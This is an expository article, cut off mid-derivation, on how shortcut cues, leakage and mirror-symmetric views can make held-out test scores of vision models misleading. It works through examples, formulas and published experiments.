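# Shortcuts and confounds in held-out tests of vision models

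## What a held-out test measures and how a shortcut passes it

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the object in a photograph or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Most current vision models are neural networks, which turn pixel values into an answer through many simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called parameters, start out random. Engineers train the network on a large set of images, each with the right answer already recorded as a label. For each image, a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network gives the right label for most of its training images.

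A model's success on its training images is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. A lookup table that paired each training image with its label would make no mistakes on those images, but it could not label a new one. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, in which they keep some images out of training and score the model on those. A model that does well in training but badly on the held-out images has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of particular training images that do not carry over to others.

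Held-out images usually come from splitting one collection at random into training and test sets. This is called an i.i.d. test because the training and test images are independent and identically distributed. It gives a fair estimate of how the model will perform on more images from the same source. In an out-of-distribution test, the images differ from the training images in some chosen way, such as the viewpoint, the background or the hospital that took the scan.

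People usually take a high i.i.d. score as evidence that the model can recognise objects or diagnose a disease, which is a much stronger claim than that it will perform similarly on new data from the same distribution.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy problem to show how a shortcut can pass a held-out test. They trained a small three-layer network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The i.i.d. test images had the same arrangement, and the network classified them easily. Its accuracy fell to chance on another set of images, in which position no longer predicted category.

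This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Shape is the *intended feature*, the property of the image that the testers want the model to have learned. Position is a *cue*, meaning any other property of the image (or of the question that comes with it) that predicts the answer. The network's rule, roughly "top right or bottom left means star", is a *shortcut*, meaning a decision rule that is based on a cue, scores well on the test at hand, and fails where the cue no longer predicts the answer. Position was also a *confound* in the i.i.d. test because it varied with shape, so nobody could tell from the score which of the two the network had used. A test can contain a confound even if no model ever exploits it.

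The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a model could have succeeded by counting white pixels instead of using position. Shape, position and pixel count each suffice to classify both the training images and the i.i.d. test images, so no amount of i.i.d. testing will show which one a model uses. An out-of-distribution test with objects of random size would expose a model that counts pixels, but it would not expose one that uses position unless the testers also moved the objects. Passing an out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts whose cues that test disrupts.

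Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut. Their network was fully connected, with separate parameters for every pixel position, whereas a convolutional network, a very common design in computer vision, applies the same filters across the whole image. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what an i.i.d. test can miss, but only weak evidence about which cues commonly used networks will pick up.

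*Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that shape and position are both valid solutions given the training set, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. That preference comes from the people who set the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the model may go by the background. The background is an unintended cue if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it is the intended feature if the aim is to classify them by habitat, in which case the bird's appearance becomes the unintended cue.

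Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers decide which correlations to call spurious. The statistical definition calls a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but very few of the papers they reviewed relied on it. They found four other grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to hold in new data, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards and acceptable by another. For example, brightness at night correlates with the size of the tides because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is not causal, but a model that used it to predict tides might do reasonably well. A complaint that a model took a shortcut is therefore unclear unless the purpose of the test is stated clearly.

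Machine-learning papers often use "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder" for the same problem. In causal statistics, a confounder is more narrowly a common cause of two variables, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for that meaning. The term "confound" is used more loosely in experimental design for anything that varies with the property under study, whether or not it causes anything.

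### A worked example

A hypothetical task has two equally common classes and a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of both the training images and the i.i.d. test images. The cue points to the right answer in *agreeing images* and to the wrong one in *conflicting images*. One model uses only the cue. A second model uses the intended feature and correctly classifies 90% of the agreeing images and 90% of the conflicting images.

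An i.i.d. test of 1,000 images will contain about 950 agreeing images and 50 conflicting ones. The first model gets all 950 agreeing images right and all 50 conflicting images wrong, for a score of 95%. The second gets 855 of the agreeing images and 45 of the conflicting ones right, for a score of 90%. Anyone choosing by the i.i.d. score would pick the first model, which has learned nothing about the intended feature.

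The order changes when the share of images whose cue agrees with the label changes. In a *balanced test*, the cue carries no information about the answer, so with two classes it agrees with the label half the time. In a *reversed test*, the cue usually points to the wrong answer.

| Test | Images in which the cue agrees with the label | Score of the model that follows only the cue | Score of the model that uses the intended feature |
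|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The arithmetic behind the table is a weighted average. Let *p* be the share of agreeing images in the test, *a* the model's accuracy on agreeing images and *c* its accuracy on conflicting images. Then

score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

For the cue follower, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, so its score is *p*, and it beats the other model whenever *p* is above 0.9. Real networks seldom use only one of these strategies, and an i.i.d. score is a poor guide to the mixture. With *p* at 0.95, the conflicting images can change the total by at most five points. A score of 95% could come from a model that fails on every conflicting image or from one that gets 95% of both kinds right.

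If the models will only be used on images from the same source, and the cue keeps its 95% agreement there, the model that follows the cue will make fewer errors, so the i.i.d. ranking is correct for that use. But the ranking does not measure how well the models have learned the intended feature.

Psychologists faced the same problem with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's small, involuntary movements. The horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

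### Three faults that look alike

A held-out score can mislead for reasons other than a shared cue. People often conflate three separate faults, although each needs a different check.

**Leakage** occurs when copies of the test images are in the training set, so the images are not really held out. This happens easily when people build collections from the same websites. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of the test images of CIFAR-10 and 10% of those of CIFAR-100, two heavily used sets of small pictures. According to *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), the training set of Spica, a collection of human ratings of image captions, contains 68.4% of the test samples of Polaris, another such collection.

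Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven well-known image collections for overlaps. They converted each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network trained on images paired with their captions, and measured the similarity between lists. They counted two images as identical if their similarity was 0.98 or more, and as near-identical if it was from 0.95 up to 0.98. LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web, contained copies of 4.64% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The figure for OpenImages was 10.67%. They then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. It classified 67.65% of the leaked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 53.54% of the rest.

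The gap is large, but leaked images made up under 5% of the test, so removing them lowered the overall score by only 0.64 points. This may be why *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which also removed near-duplicates from its test sets, reported that they barely affected its results. The gap could also overstate the effect of memorisation, since pictures that people copy around the web may be easier to recognise. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) addressed a similar objection in tests of models that classify malware converted into images. It compared copied and uncopied test images with the same mix of malware families. A separate experiment showed that the fall in accuracy after deduplication came from the test images that had copies in training, not from the smaller training set.

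Leakage can also push a score down. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the training set, and 778 of those copies had a different label. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 29.18% of the 778 correctly, compared with 80.37% of the whole validation set. Ramos and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign of memorisation. It probably is in part, but an image with two different labels is likely to be ambiguous, which could lower accuracy too.

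A model can pass a held-out test by using a cue that the training and test images share, even if every test image is new. The stars and moons have this fault, and removing duplicates would not fix it. Collecting more images from the same source would not help either, because the new ones would have the same cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins for such cues. Some come from the world. Waterbirds spend their time near water, and even a perfectly random sample of bird photographs would reflect that. Others come from how the images were collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove the second kind of cue, but to remove the first, testers have to deliberately depart from the natural mix of images.

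In many out-of-distribution tests, researchers hold out a whole condition, such as a drawing style or a viewpoint, and treat success as a sign that the model can handle something new. This inference fails if the model can reduce the held-out condition to one it has already seen.

In the simplest case, the condition that a test is meant to hold out was already in the training data. CLIP did remarkably well on sketches and paintings, in tests that researchers had designed for models trained almost entirely on photographs. Leakage was an obvious possible explanation, so *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images. The retrained models lost little accuracy, which seemed to show that CLIP could generalise to new styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann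 and colleagues, 2024) then examined the pruned training set and found that at least 6.4% of it, around 11 million images, still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions. A model can learn a style from such images even if none of them is a copy of a test image.

To measure the effect, they trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images with the renditions filtered out. It scored 17.81% on test sets cleaned to contain only renditions. When they swapped 13 million of the natural images for as many renditions, the score rose to 40.78%, while accuracy on natural images barely changed (39.72% before, 38.97% after). Some ability does transfer from natural images to renditions, but more than half of the apparent ability to handle an unseen style came from having seen that style in training.

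A condition can also be absent from the training images and still require little beyond what the network learned from them. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) found that networks recognised objects in held-out orientations mainly where the new view looked like a familiar view rotated within the picture plane. Mirror views of a symmetric object pose the same problem for a test, because each is the left-right reflection of another view that the network may already have seen.

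## Why a test split can miss a shortcut, and which cues networks prefer

### How much the score leaves open

The weighted average from the worked example also shows how much an i.i.d. score can hide. Let *A* be the overall score and *r* the share of agreeing images (written *p* in that example). Someone who knows only *A* and *r* cannot work out the separate accuracies on agreeing and conflicting images. But the accuracy on agreeing images cannot exceed 100%, so those images contribute at most *r* to the total, and the conflicting images must supply the rest. Therefore

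accuracy on conflicting images ≥ (*A* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose a model scores 96% on a test in which the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time. The bound is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. At the other extreme, the model could get every conflicting image right and 95.8% of the agreeing ones, which also gives 96%. Its accuracy on conflicting images may therefore lie anywhere from 20% to 100%. The same score is much more informative when conflicting images are common:

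| Share of agreeing images | Lowest possible accuracy on conflicting images, given a score of 96% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 96% to just under 100% | 0% |

At *r* = 1 there are no conflicting images, so the formula divides by zero and a test of any size gives no information about them. When *r* is below 1, testers can score the conflicting images separately, but only if they have thought of the cue and recorded it. Even then, with only about 50 conflicting images, as in the worked example, the standard error is about four percentage points if the true accuracy is 90%.

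When a dataset contains several cues, images in which all of them mislead are even rarer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) added four cues to photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. A network trained on these images scored 99.2% on the i.i.d. test but 0.0% on the worst of the 16 groups defined by which cues disagreed with the label. If the cues vary independently, all four mislead in about one image in 160,000, so a test of a few thousand images will rarely contain one. A majority vote among the four cues, with ties broken at random, would score 99.3% without using any information about the animal.

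The training loss can hide a shortcut in the same way, since it is also an average over mostly agreeing images. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, studied models that predict the sound of an event from video. They proved that if the look of the scene always identifies the event, a predictor based on looks has exactly the same training error as one based on the event. They then trained such models on simulated data and tested them with the link between look and event broken. The error was 0.1816 when the link had been perfect in training, but only 0.0026 when it had held for 95% of the examples. A few exceptions were enough to steer training away from the cue in that simulation but not in Alavi's photographs, so something besides the cue's reliability must influence which rule a network learns.

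### Many models with the same score

Training is partly random, so one procedure can produce different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. When a shortcut arises this way, a model that used only the intended feature would score just as well, but nothing in the procedure selects that model. Other shortcuts have a different origin, which the paper calls structural. For example, surgeons' ink marks around skin lesions may reflect a doctor's judgement that used information missing from the photograph, so the model with the best i.i.d. score has to use them.

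"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compared 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on the i.i.d. test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's i.i.d. accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and poses, two copies gave different answers for 50.9% of the images on average, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet images of the same classes.

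The closest evidence that the seed changes reliance on a particular cue comes from the paper's language experiments, since these image tests do not identify a cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, and checked whether their ratings linked professions to men or women. The correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, while their test scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

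Underspecification explains why equally good models differ, but it explains much less of why they fail. Pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 points, while changing the seed changed the result by only two or three. All 50 networks lost most of their accuracy, which suggests that training favours some rules over others quite consistently.

### Simple cues

Training may favour simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. One cut is enough if a single point on the feature's axis separates the two classes, but a classifier needs six cuts if the classes alternate in seven bands along the axis, which they call a 7-slab feature.

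They proved that a network with one hidden layer will rely almost entirely on a one-cut feature even when a two-cut feature predicts the label equally well. The proof assumes that all other inputs are random noise, that there are many inputs, and that training starts from small random weights. It covers only a fixed number of early training steps, by the end of which the network already classifies new data almost perfectly.

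Shah and colleagues tested the idea on images by stacking small pictures in pairs. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Their answers did not change when the photographs were swapped at random between images, but performance fell to chance when the digits were swapped. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% with photographs alone. But that score also means that the digits were the more reliable guide in practice, so the result does not show that networks can prefer a simpler cue to a more reliable one.

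In another of their experiments, the shortcut lowered even the i.i.d. score. The data had one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy, along with many complex 7-slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100%. With the simple feature present, six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and fell to 50% when the experimenters randomised that feature. A search over the main training settings did not help, and neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the networks use the complex features.

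The definition is hard to apply to photographs. Shah and colleagues could count cuts because they had built the features themselves, and their claim that the cues in real images are simple is a hypothesis. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say the field depends on semi-artificial images because it lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

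### Margins and gradients

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) argue that simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also rely on cues when the intended feature is just as easy to use. They studied deliberately easy tasks, in which the intended feature predicts the label perfectly with a linear boundary and has the same distribution in training and testing. The cue takes only two values, is a separate part of the input, and varies independently of the intended feature within each class.

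Their analysis concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss functions slowly approaches the *max-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. Equivalently, this boundary has the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class.

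This preference does no harm in the simplest case, where the intended feature and the cue each take two values. The data then form four points, and the max-margin boundary ignores the cue no matter how often the cue agrees with the label. With real images, however, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate images by the intended feature grow with the number of images. They do not explain this, but suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases.

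The growth makes the cue attractive. Let *M* be the size of the weights needed to classify all the training images by the intended feature, and *m* the size needed for the conflicting images alone. Since conflicting images are few, *m* is much smaller than *M*. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for the agreeing images and the intended feature for the remainder. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. For a cue with values +1 and −1, they prove that its weight *w* satisfies

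1 − 2√(*m*/*M*) ≤ *w* ≤ *M*/*m* − 1.

If *m* is 4% of *M*, *w* is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue lowers an image's score by 2*w*, so an agreeing image that scored 1 now scores −0.2 or lower, and the classifier gets it wrong. As conflicting images become as common as agreeing ones, *m* approaches *M* and the upper limit on *w* falls towards zero.

A *statistical skew* also arises because training stops after a finite time. In the four-point example, the first training steps raise the cue's weight in proportion to 2*r* − 1, which is 0.9 when the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time and zero when it agrees half the time. Later steps would undo this, but they shrink as the fit improves. The cue's relative influence fades in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving it takes roughly the square of the time already spent.

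Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two effects by copying images. They built a training set with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting images, then duplicated the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the original set, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added.

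In another of their experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. When every test image had the green tint, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace the fall to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a check for correlation between tint and label would have missed.

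Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also attribute shortcut learning to the tendency towards a maximum margin. In their linear task, the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. The cue is less reliable but has larger numerical values, which enlarge the gradients of its weights. The trained model used the cue for images where it matched the label and overfitted the rest, and its test accuracy was worse than guessing. The training loss had fallen to about one billionth, so training had not stalled on a poor solution. Gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, was enough to cause this failure.

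This account conflicts with that of Shah and colleagues on the effect of a large margin. In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, the boundary with the largest margin uses all the features and is robust, but networks do not find it. For Puli and colleagues, the problem is that training pursues a large margin at all. However, Shah and colleagues analysed the early training steps of a nonlinear network, while the margin arguments describe where a linear model ends up after very long training. A method that enlarges margins might therefore help in one setting and hurt in the other, and neither theory establishes which setting is closer to a large network trained on photographs.

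### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data that varied one while holding the other fixed, and found that networks sometimes use a more available feature over a more predictive one. They also found that common vision networks relied on unintended features in naturalistic images more than the statistics of the data alone would justify.

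They derive this bias for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but not for a linear one, which is hard to reconcile with the failures of linear models described above. The difference may lie in the data. A geometric skew arises only when using the intended feature requires larger weights as the training set grows, and a model that represents each feature as a single number would not show this effect.

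A linear model by Alavi shows how each property could matter under different conditions. It assumes that the intended feature and the cues are independent within each class. If the training data contain exceptions to every feature and the sample is very large, the influence of each feature is log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is now the share of images in which that feature points to the right label. An intended feature that is right 90% of the time has an influence of about 2.2, and a cue that is right 95% of the time has about 2.9, so the model follows the cue when the two conflict. Influences add up, so three cues that are each right only 80% of the time (about 1.4 each) can together outweigh the intended feature. If the training data contain no exceptions, every feature is equally predictive, and its influence is the square of its numerical size, so a cue twice as large has four times the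 influence.

Availability is harder to measure in a real network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties can't be cleanly separated once training has begun. In the Waterbirds images, with their land and water backgrounds, the measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned more slowly than another.

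### Cues planted in ordinary images

A planted cue avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter knows what it is and how often it agrees with the label. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) used one in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* to compare convolutional networks with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and vision transformers. MLPs are fully connected, like the network that confused stars and moons. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine information across all of them, usually with added numbers called positional encodings that mark where each patch was.

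Suhail and colleagues placed a 4 × 4 pixel white square in each training image, in a location that depended on the image's class. In other runs, they changed the brightness of one region instead. They measured how much accuracy dropped when the test set lacked the planted cue. With the white square, accuracy was almost perfect when the cue was present and much lower when it was absent. Vision transformers with positional encodings lost the most accuracy, followed by MLPs and then convolutional networks. Higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each training step, increased the drop.

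The paper is a two-page student abstract that gives these results as charts. It is also inconsistent about transformers without positional encodings, which are especially prone to shortcuts according to its summary but close to convolutional networks according to its results section. The square's location always matched the class in the training images, so they contained no evidence against the shortcut. The second test removed the square instead of making it point to a wrong class, so a network might do badly there partly because it was never trained on images without a square.

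Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, blended a texture into each CIFAR-10 photograph, using one texture for each of the ten classes. They varied how often the texture matched the photograph's class, and tested on images where the two conflicted. In one set of experiments, they fitted only a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of seven fixed representations, mostly the outputs of pretrained networks. In another, they trained two convolutional networks from scratch.

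| Texture agrees with label in training | Probe: matched images correct | Probe: conflicting images correct | Probe: answers that follow the texture | From scratch: conflicting images correct | From scratch: answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
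| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The columns for texture answers count only conflicting images. As the texture became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on matched images and fell on conflicting ones. For the probes, most of the fall came as reliability went from 75% to 100%, which removed the last exceptions from the training images. The networks trained from scratch followed the texture on most conflicting images even when it had been right only half the time in training.

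Park and colleagues describe the matched images as keeping the training correlation, but the 91.3% score they report is too high for that to be literally true. If the texture had agreed in 75% of the matched images, the 44.9% accuracy on conflicting images would have capped the score at 86.2%, by the formula at the start of this section. The texture probably agreed in all of the matched images, so the matched-image column should not be read as an i.i.d. score.

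Two of their probes, both using the same pretrained vision transformer, show that similar scores on matched images can hide very different reliance on texture. One was trained on images whose texture agreed with the label half the time, the other on degraded images whose texture always agreed. They scored 89.4% and 89.1% on matched images, but 72.5% and 3.7% on conflicting ones. Degrading the images did not prevent the shortcut, because texture still predicted the label.

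Park and colleagues also varied the strength of the texture, which comes close to varying availability while holding predictivity fixed. When the texture was right 75% of the time, raising its strength from 0.15 to 0.50 increased the share of answers that followed the texture from 18.9% to 34.3%. When the texture was right no more often than chance, the same change increased that share only from 3.3% to 5.6%. A stronger texture also hides more of the object, so some of the effect may come from making the intended feature harder to see.

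Early training on an unreliable texture did not stop networks from relying on texture later. Park and colleagues took the networks trained from scratch on images whose texture predicted the label no better than chance, and trained them for one pass on images with a highly predictive texture. Accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero in every condition.

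The two studies found opposite results about which kind of network is safer. Park and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with a perfectly predictive texture. A network based on attention, the mechanism in transformers, still recognised 48.0% of conflicting images, compared with 3.2% for a convolutional network. Suhail and colleagues found the reverse order with a white square. A likely reason is that positional encodings make location easy for a transformer to read, while convolutional filters are well suited to detecting texture. A ranking of networks based on one planted cue may therefore not hold for another.

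Planted cues also fit an assumption that Nagarajan and colleagues and Alavi make in their proofs, that the cue varies independently of the object within each class. The experimenter ensures this by adding the cue as a separate layer. In natural photographs, the cue and the object often vary together. For example, birds on open water may also be farther from the camera and appear smaller, so the background varies with how visible the bird is. Agreement between these theories and planted-cue experiments is therefore weaker support for the theories than it looks. Such experiments also cannot show how common strong cues are in ordinary collections, because the experimenter chose the strength.

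The cat-and-dog network was also trained from scratch, which is not common practice. When Alavi retrained only its last layer, using images with the planted cues randomised, accuracy on the worst group rose from 0.0% to just 19.0%, because the earlier layers had learned little about the animals. Alavi did the same with a network pretrained on ImageNet, using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Retraining the last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%. The tasks differ, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap, but the second network had clearly learned the features needed to recognise the birds, and its original last layer used them poorly.

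## Why an unseen view of a symmetric object may not be new

Anyone who suspects a planted texture or white square can look for it in the image, but no single image contains the cue that mirror symmetry creates. Suppose a network trains on a *partially seen object*, one that appears in training from only some orientations, and is then tested on the others. The testers want to know whether the network has learned the object's three-dimensional shape well enough to recognise it from new directions. But if the object is symmetric, some of the test views may be mirror views (reflections) of training views, and a network can recognise those by matching flat pictures.

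### The geometry

Stand a symmetric object upright, facing the camera, so that its plane of symmetry runs from front to back. Describe each point by its distance *a* to the right of that plane, its height *b* and its distance *c* towards the camera. Symmetry means that every point (*a*, *b*, *c*) has a twin at (−*a*, *b*, *c*). Turning the object by an angle θ about the vertical axis moves the first point to

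(*a* cos θ + *c* sin θ, *b*, *c* cos θ − *a* sin θ).

Reflecting the scene left to right changes the sign of the first coordinate:

(−*a* cos θ − *c* sin θ, *b*, *c* cos θ − *a* sin θ).

If the object turns by −θ instead, the twin lands on this position. The same holds for every pair of points, so the mirrored picture of the object at θ is a picture of the object at −θ. For example, a car with its nose turned 30° to the left is the reflection of the same car with its nose turned 30° to the right.

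Depth matches too, so the same parts hide one another and parts near the camera look equally enlarged in both views. The result therefore holds for ordinary perspective cameras. Wu, Jakab and colleagues (2021) prove it for any pose, not just for turns about a vertical axis, in their paper on *DOVE*, a method for learning 3D models of animals from videos.

A mirror view matches a reflected training view exactly only under certain conditions. The object's markings must be symmetric, which rules out a racing car with a number on one door. The lighting must be symmetric as seen from the camera, since a lamp on the left of the scene would be on the right in the reflection. The object must be centred and the background plain or symmetric. An animal's posture also matters, because a horse raising its left foreleg appears in reflection to be raising its right one. Computer-rendered objects on a plain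 background can meet all these conditions, but photographs usually break some of them. The mirror view in a photograph is then only similar to the reflected training view, though that may still be enough for a network to recognise it.

In *mental rotation* tasks, the viewer decides whether a second picture shows the same shape rotated or its mirror image. Both answers are right for a mirror-symmetric shape, so some tests have to exclude such shapes. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), for example, discards block shapes that are mirror-symmetric across one axis before generating its picture pairs.

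An object's outline can repeat even when the object has no symmetry. A distant camera approximates a parallel projection, which drops the depth coordinate. Turning an object by 180° about the vertical axis sends (*a*, *b*, *c*) to (−*a*, *b*, −*c*), where *c* is depth, so without depth the turn is a left-right reflection. The outline from behind is therefore the mirror image of the outline from in front, although the surface inside it is different.

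For a symmetric object, the view at −θ mirrors the view at θ. A half turn mirrors the outline again, so the outline at 180° − θ is the same as the outline at θ. Early in training, when Wu and colleagues' model relied mainly on outlines, it could not distinguish an animal facing partly towards the camera from one facing partly away. They solved this by comparing just those two poses at each training step, whereas an earlier method had tried about 40.

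If training covers orientations from 0° to 90°, every other orientation φ of a symmetric object has a counterpart in the training range:

| Test orientation φ | Training view it corresponds to | What the two pictures share |
|---|---|---|
| 90° to 180° | 180° − φ | The outline |
| 180° to 270° | φ − 180° | The outline, mirrored |
| 270° to 360° | 360° − φ | The whole picture, mirrored |

The first two rows assume parallel projection. Under that assumption, training views from a quarter turn, together with the mirrored copies that flip augmentation adds, include every outline the object can show as it rotates about its vertical axis. A test on plain silhouettes would therefore contain no new images.

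### What this does to an average

Suppose a network trains on partially seen objects from 0° to 90°, with flip augmentation, and the test covers the other 270° evenly. The objects are symmetric and meet the conditions above. The views from 270° to 360° are mirror views of training images and make up one third of the test. If the network gets 98% of them right but only 20% of the rest, its average is

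⅓ × 98% + ⅔ × 20% = 46%.

Reading 46% as the accuracy on new views would overstate that accuracy by more than a factor of two. Without separate scores for mirror views and the other two thirds of the test, an average of 46% is compatible with any accuracy from 19% to 69% on those two thirds. This range comes from the bound in the previous section, with mirror views as the agreeing images.

These accuracies are invented. Flip augmentation does not guarantee near-perfect accuracy on mirror views. *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?* (2015) examined models that locate the parts of an object. The models were trained on mirrored copies as well as originals, but for some pictures they still gave quite different results for the original and its reflection. Testers therefore have to measure accuracy on mirror views instead of assuming it.

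The share of mirror views in the test depends on both the position and width of the training range. If training covers 0° to some angle *w* of at most 180°, mirror views make up *w* / (360° − *w*) of the test. That is 14% for a range of 45°, a third for 90°, and the whole test for 180°. If the 90° range is centred on the front view, from −45° to 45°, the reflection of each training view is also in training, so the test contains no mirror views. An object that also looks the same from front and back has a second plane of symmetry, so training from 0° to 90° with flips covers the full circle. The remaining two thirds of the test would then be familiar too.

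The same calculation applies to current tests of large pretrained networks. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) gives such networks reference pictures from selected angle ranges, then tests whether they can mark out objects from 15 categories seen from other angles. The number of mirror views in such a split depends on which angles it leaves out and how symmetric the objects are.

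For a symmetric object, flip augmentation in effect adds unseen orientations to the training set. Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Augment Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, say that a flip resembles a 180° rotation when the object is symmetric and the background uniform. By the geometry above, this is exact only for side views, since a flip turns a 90° view into a 270° view, but a 30° view into a 330° view, which is only 60° away. They trained networks on grey, untextured toys to give similar internal responses to different pictures of the same toy. Adding flips brought no further benefit once the training pairs included rotations of up to 360°, but adding rotations to flips always helped. This fits the geometry, because full rotation already supplies the views that a flip would add for a symmetric toy, and many others.

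### Virtual views in people and monkeys

Researchers on human vision described the same geometry in the early 1990s, but saw it as an advantage that a good recognition system should exploit. They called the extra pictures *virtual views*. In *Recognition and Structure from One 2D Model View* (1992), Poggio and Vetter proved that one view of a symmetric object is enough in principle to recognise it from any other direction, while an object without symmetry needs two.

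The coordinates above show why. In a picture taken at angle θ, a point and its twin have the horizontal positions

*x*₁ = *a* cos θ + *c* sin θ and *x*₂ = −*a* cos θ + *c* sin θ.

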